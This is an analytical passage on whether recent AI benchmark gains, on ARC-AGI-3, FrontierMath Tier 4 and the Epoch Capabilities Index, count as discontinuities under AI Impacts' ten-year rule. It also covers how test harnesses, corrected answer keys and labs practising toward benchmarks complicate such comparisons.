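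The three researchers also relied on the company's training methods, its computing infrastructure and the work of many colleagues, most of whom weren't working on olympiad problems. If only the work aimed at the olympiad counts, a tiny project reached a result that several laboratories had wanted for years, and Christiano's third condition, a large new project aimed at the metric, wasn't met. The effort was huge, and the field one of the most crowded in AI, if everything that went into the model is included. His theory depends on counting the people trying to improve a particular score, and that count is much less informative when a general model can raise scores that hardly anyone was working on.

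## Language-model benchmarks whose first score is close to zero

The olympiad medals went to general models that few people had tuned for the contest, and most new AI benchmarks now raise the same problem. An organisation writes tasks that people can do but current language models mostly can't, tests the leading models itself, and publishes scores near zero. Within months the large laboratories release their next general models, and the best score rises sharply.

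As with Benchmark B, the only earlier score on a new language-model benchmark comes from the makers' own test. The makers of B ran a throwaway program, but the makers of language-model benchmarks run the strongest systems available, and the first score is low largely because of how they choose the tasks. Suppose a test-maker has 1,000 tasks, the best model solves 600, and the test-maker publishes the other 400 as a new benchmark. The launch score is zero. If the next model solves the original 600 and 100 of the other 400, the best score rises from 60 to 70 percent on the full set of tasks, but from 0 to 25 percent on the benchmark.

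Prior effort is as hard to count here as it was for the olympiad, because the total depends on whether it includes work on the general model. Neither way of counting distinguishes one new benchmark from another, so it helps to ask how much work had gone into similar tasks and whether a laboratory practised for the test.

### ARC-AGI-1, from 2019 to o3

François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, which takes a person about 30 seconds.

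The benchmark's early contests drew many entrants but offered little prize money. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first contest, in 2020, had 913 teams competing for a prize pool of $20,000. The winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and that approach dominated for three more years. Contests in 2022 and 2023 offered $100,000 each.

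In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop's ARC Prize offered over $1 million and drew 1,430 teams. Its breakthrough was test-time training, in which a neural network trains briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the top score as 53.5 percent, while the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives 55.5 percent for a team called MindsAI.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, scored well above both. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), gives its preview version scores of 75 percent at $200 a task and 88 percent at over $1,000 a task. The contest entries ran under tight computing limits and on a different hidden set of tasks, so the two kinds of score don't really belong in one series.

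Joining the 2020 and 2024 contests into one trend anyway gives a rise of 33.5 points, or about 8.4 a year. At that rate, o3 was roughly two and a half years ahead of trend at the cheaper setting and four at the more expensive one, both well short of ten years. Records between the two contests wouldn't change this, because AI Impacts' rule uses only the first and last points of a trend.

Part of o3's lead came from spending more. By November 2025, according to the same post, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75 percent for about 49 cents a task, roughly 1/400 of what o3 had cost. The result was also narrower than it looked. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the tasks have a very specific structure, in which each has a single correct answer and solving it means finding the simplest rule that fits.

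### How ARC-AGI-3 turns play into a score

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The makers considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of ten ordinary people finished it on their first attempt. They test the companies' models on 55 unpublished games.

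A model earns credit by finishing levels in few actions:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

The human baseline is the number of actions a typical successful tester took. A model that takes twice as many gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 percent, at which point the test stops. Later levels count for more, so the first three levels of a five-level game make up only 40 percent of the game's score.

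These rules make low scores very sensitive to a few levels. A total of 0.5 percent over 55 games equals about a quarter of one perfectly played game. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a model that cleared three levels of one game and then spent about 490 actions on the fourth, cycling through five theories that contradicted one another. Its score on the game could have risen sharply if it had understood that level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers a later test, reports that leading models generally play about as efficiently as a person once they understand how a game works.

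ARC-AGI-3 had one small contest before its launch. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that 12 entries arrived in 30 days in the summer of 2025, and that the organisers tested eight of them on three private games. The winning entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 percent. It was a small image-processing network, with no language model, that learned which clicks changed the screen, and it used about 256,000 actions. The organisers concluded that some preview games were too easy for random search and made the later games more resistant to it, so 12.58 percent is a poor baseline for the full benchmark.

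### The years-ahead calculation for ARC-AGI-3

The full ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out on 25 March 2026. The best launch score was 0.50 percent, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models then scored lower, at 0.43 and 0.18 percent. After that, records came quickly. The table compares each record with the trend from the launch to the previous record.

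| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Against a straight line | Against steady percentage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | | |
| 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | no rate yet | no rate yet |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.78% | 13 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 10 months ahead | 5 weeks ahead |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 3 months ahead | 3 weeks behind |

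In the last row, the record rose 29.66 points in the 121 days to 24 July, or about a quarter of a point a day. At that rate, Astra's further 32.54 points would have taken 133 days. They took 41, so Astra was 92 days early. The launch score and the 24 July headline alone would give the same answer for Astra, but Opus 5 would have to be excluded because it would lack a second predecessor.

None of these results is close to ten years ahead of the previous trend, and no result after early July could have been. By 9 July the record was rising at about 25 points a year, so a ten-year jump would have required about 250 points on a scale that stops at 100. AI Impacts mostly applied its threshold to metrics such as ship size, where earlier progress was slow and the scale had no upper limit. On a benchmark where scores go from about zero to 100 within a year, the calculation will almost always return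 "no discontinuity".

The 9 July result could have been an exception, because its whole trend is the rise from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. In June ARC Prize changed its official prompt because it had noticed that GPT and Gemini models, unlike the others, weren't writing their thoughts into their replies and so had little to carry forward to the next turn. It didn't re-test the six models it had already scored, which would have cost about $40,000. If one of them would have scored 1.4 percent in March with the new prompt, the earlier rate would have been a tenth of what the table assumes. GPT-5.6 Sol would then have been more than 11 years ahead on a straight line, and a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

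The September figure is less sensitive to the starting score. A launch score of 0.2 or 1 percent instead of 0.5 would change its exponential version by less than a week. Even if the series starts from the preview contest's 12.58 percent, Astra is only about 1.6 years ahead.

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists later models at or near the maximum score, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46 percent on 13 October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72 percent on 9 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00 percent on 17 November. Rival laboratories took six to ten weeks to reach these scores, whereas StarCraft researchers had not beaten AlphaStar's rating after six years.

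### What the harness adds

The same leaderboard lists Astra at 99.95 percent rather than 62.7. The difference comes from the harness, the software that feeds a model observations, memory and tools during a test.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI switched on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the reasoning between turns, and the other, compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent while it produced a sixth as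 much output. OpenAI put the average human tester's score at 48 percent.

OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize later ran Astra in both kinds of set-up and also found a large gap. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface, Astra scored 62.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. In a "Provider Adapter" harness with the two OpenAI features, its best run scored 99.9 percent and cost less, and it scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning switched off.

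ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should cope with the minimal interface, and it wants to compare companies on equal terms. But the interface affected companies unequally if it removed something that one of them had trained its models to use. The Decoder reports a related dispute over whether the official harness relied on an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If it did, part of the gap between Sol and Opus 5 in July was due to the interface. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's records relied on "heavy prompt optimization". ARC Prize's account doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3, since the adapter it describes changed how the model kept its memory and gave no advice about the games.

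The Standard figure is the right one for a record series, because the earlier records also came from a minimal interface. Many reports instead compare Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, and TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so. If the threefold gain on the public games carried over to the hidden ones, which nobody has shown, Sol's comparable figure would be about 22 percent.

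Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a harness built on Claude Opus 4.6, in which one copy of the model directs others and reads only their short summaries. Symbolica, an outside company, claims that on the benchmark's first day this system scored 36.08 percent on the public games, against about 0.25 percent for the same model alone. Nobody has verified the figure. If it is right, Claude Opus 4.6 with this harness did nearly three times as well on those games in March as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the official harness in July.

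Such gains don't always transfer. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working on three public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. On one, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent, and on another the model scored 0 with and without it. This is one reason ARC Prize keeps specially built harnesses off its official list.

Tufa Labs, which had won the preview contest, later won a prize in the 2026 contest with a lightweight harness around an openly available language model. According to ARC Prize, the team attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images, and found that hand-crafted tools hurt performance. So even a team working directly on the benchmark depended mostly on other people's work on general models.

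### FrontierMath Tier 4 and a corrected test set

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems with checkable answers, and Tier 4 contains the hardest. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best model at the tier's launch in July 2025 solved about 5 percent of 50 problems, or two or three. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. OpenAI rounds this to 98 and describes it as reaching the benchmark's ceiling.

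The two scores come from different tests. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. Such a correction hardly affects a model that solves two problems, but it matters a lot for a strong model, which loses marks whenever the answer key is wrong. If seven problems were dropped because they had no usable answer, a model that solved all the others would have scored 86 percent on the old version and 100 percent on the new one.

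Corrections alone can't raise the number of solved problems from three to more than forty, so most of the rise must come from better models. But a yearly rate calculated from scores on both versions of the test would mix the models' progress with the effect of Epoch's corrections. Measuring how far ahead of trend Astra was would require running the models of 2025 and early 2026 on the corrected problems.

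### The smooth line through many benchmarks

Progress looks much steadier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number estimated from its scores on many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. Scores on Tier 4 went from almost zero to almost full marks in roughly the same period.

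A steady index and a leaping benchmark are compatible because a test score follows an S-shaped curve as ability rises. Roughly, the index treats each benchmark as having a difficulty:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

Suppose a benchmark has difficulty 160 and slope 0.4. A model at 150 on the index would score 2 percent, one at 155 would score 12 percent, one at 160 would score 50 percent and one at 165 would score 88 percent. If the index climbs a steady 15 points a year, these models are four months apart, and scores rise from 2 to 88 percent in a year. Makers of hard tests set the difficulty just above the level of current models, so the steep part of the curve comes soon after launch.

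ARC-AGI-3 only partly fits this account. Its records rose by 1, 6, 22 and 33 points, which looks like acceleration, but the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100) grew more evenly, by factors of about 3, 5.5, 5 and 4. But at 15 points a year the index would have moved less than 7 points between the launch and Astra, so each point would have had to multiply the odds by about 2.4, compared with only 1.5 in the example above. Either ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually steep test, or models improved faster at this kind of task than in general. The comparison is rough because an ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on efficiency and isn't a simple pass rate.

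Pooling can hide a jump of the second kind. If a model suddenly learns to explore unfamiliar games, that affects a few of the tests behind the index and barely moves the total. The index's units also come from fitting a curve to past scores, so they are open to Yudkowsky's complaint about stones in Go, that somebody could choose a measure on which history looks smooth. The index can still rule out a jump across the board. If Astra had improved sharply on most tests at once, its index score would have risen unusually fast, but 17 points in 13 months is close to the earlier pace. ARC Prize's description of Astra as a "step-function change" may hold for learning new games without holding for language models in general.

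The ten-year threshold is also very high here. A ten-year jump on the index would be about 150 points, more than three times the difference between GPT-4's and Astra's scores.

### Signs that a laboratory aimed at a benchmark

A laboratory can practise for a hidden test without seeing it. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this works for the earlier puzzles. The laboratory has a model write similar tasks and solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains on the reasoning that worked, and repeats the process. Millions of practice tasks can cover the possibilities so densely that the hidden tasks are no longer new to the model. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, "either incidentally or intentionally".

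In its reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is ARC's own colour code, although the test gave it only grids of numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. This is good evidence that ARC tasks were well represented in the training data, but weak evidence that Google was trying to raise its ARC score, because ARC puzzles had been public since 2019.

On ARC-AGI-3, a gap between public and hidden scores is weak evidence that a model has practised on the public games, because the makers deliberately made those games easier. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the hidden ones.

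Comparing closely related benchmarks is more informative. On ARC Prize's leaderboard, Sol has 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.78 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5, from late September, has 83.9 and 72.44. The newer model scores lower on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and about nine times as high on the games of ARC-AGI-3. One would expect this pattern if Anthropic had trained it on similar games, but also if ARC Prize had tested it with a harness that gave it more help, and the leaderboard doesn't name the harness behind each score. A researcher with access to the index's data could make such comparisons more systematically by predicting each model's score on one benchmark from its scores on all the others and looking for scores far above the prediction.

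Sometimes the most direct evidence of prior effort is what a laboratory publishes. OpenAI's July post shows that its staff were working on their ARC-AGI-3 result, or at least on the settings that produced it, five weeks before Astra's launch. OpenAI doesn't say in the post whether anyone trained Astra on similar games. An outsider can't tell from the score, because a company might have reached 62.7 percent either by generating thousands of practice games that spring, which would be a serious attempt on the benchmark, or by simply building a better general model, which would not.
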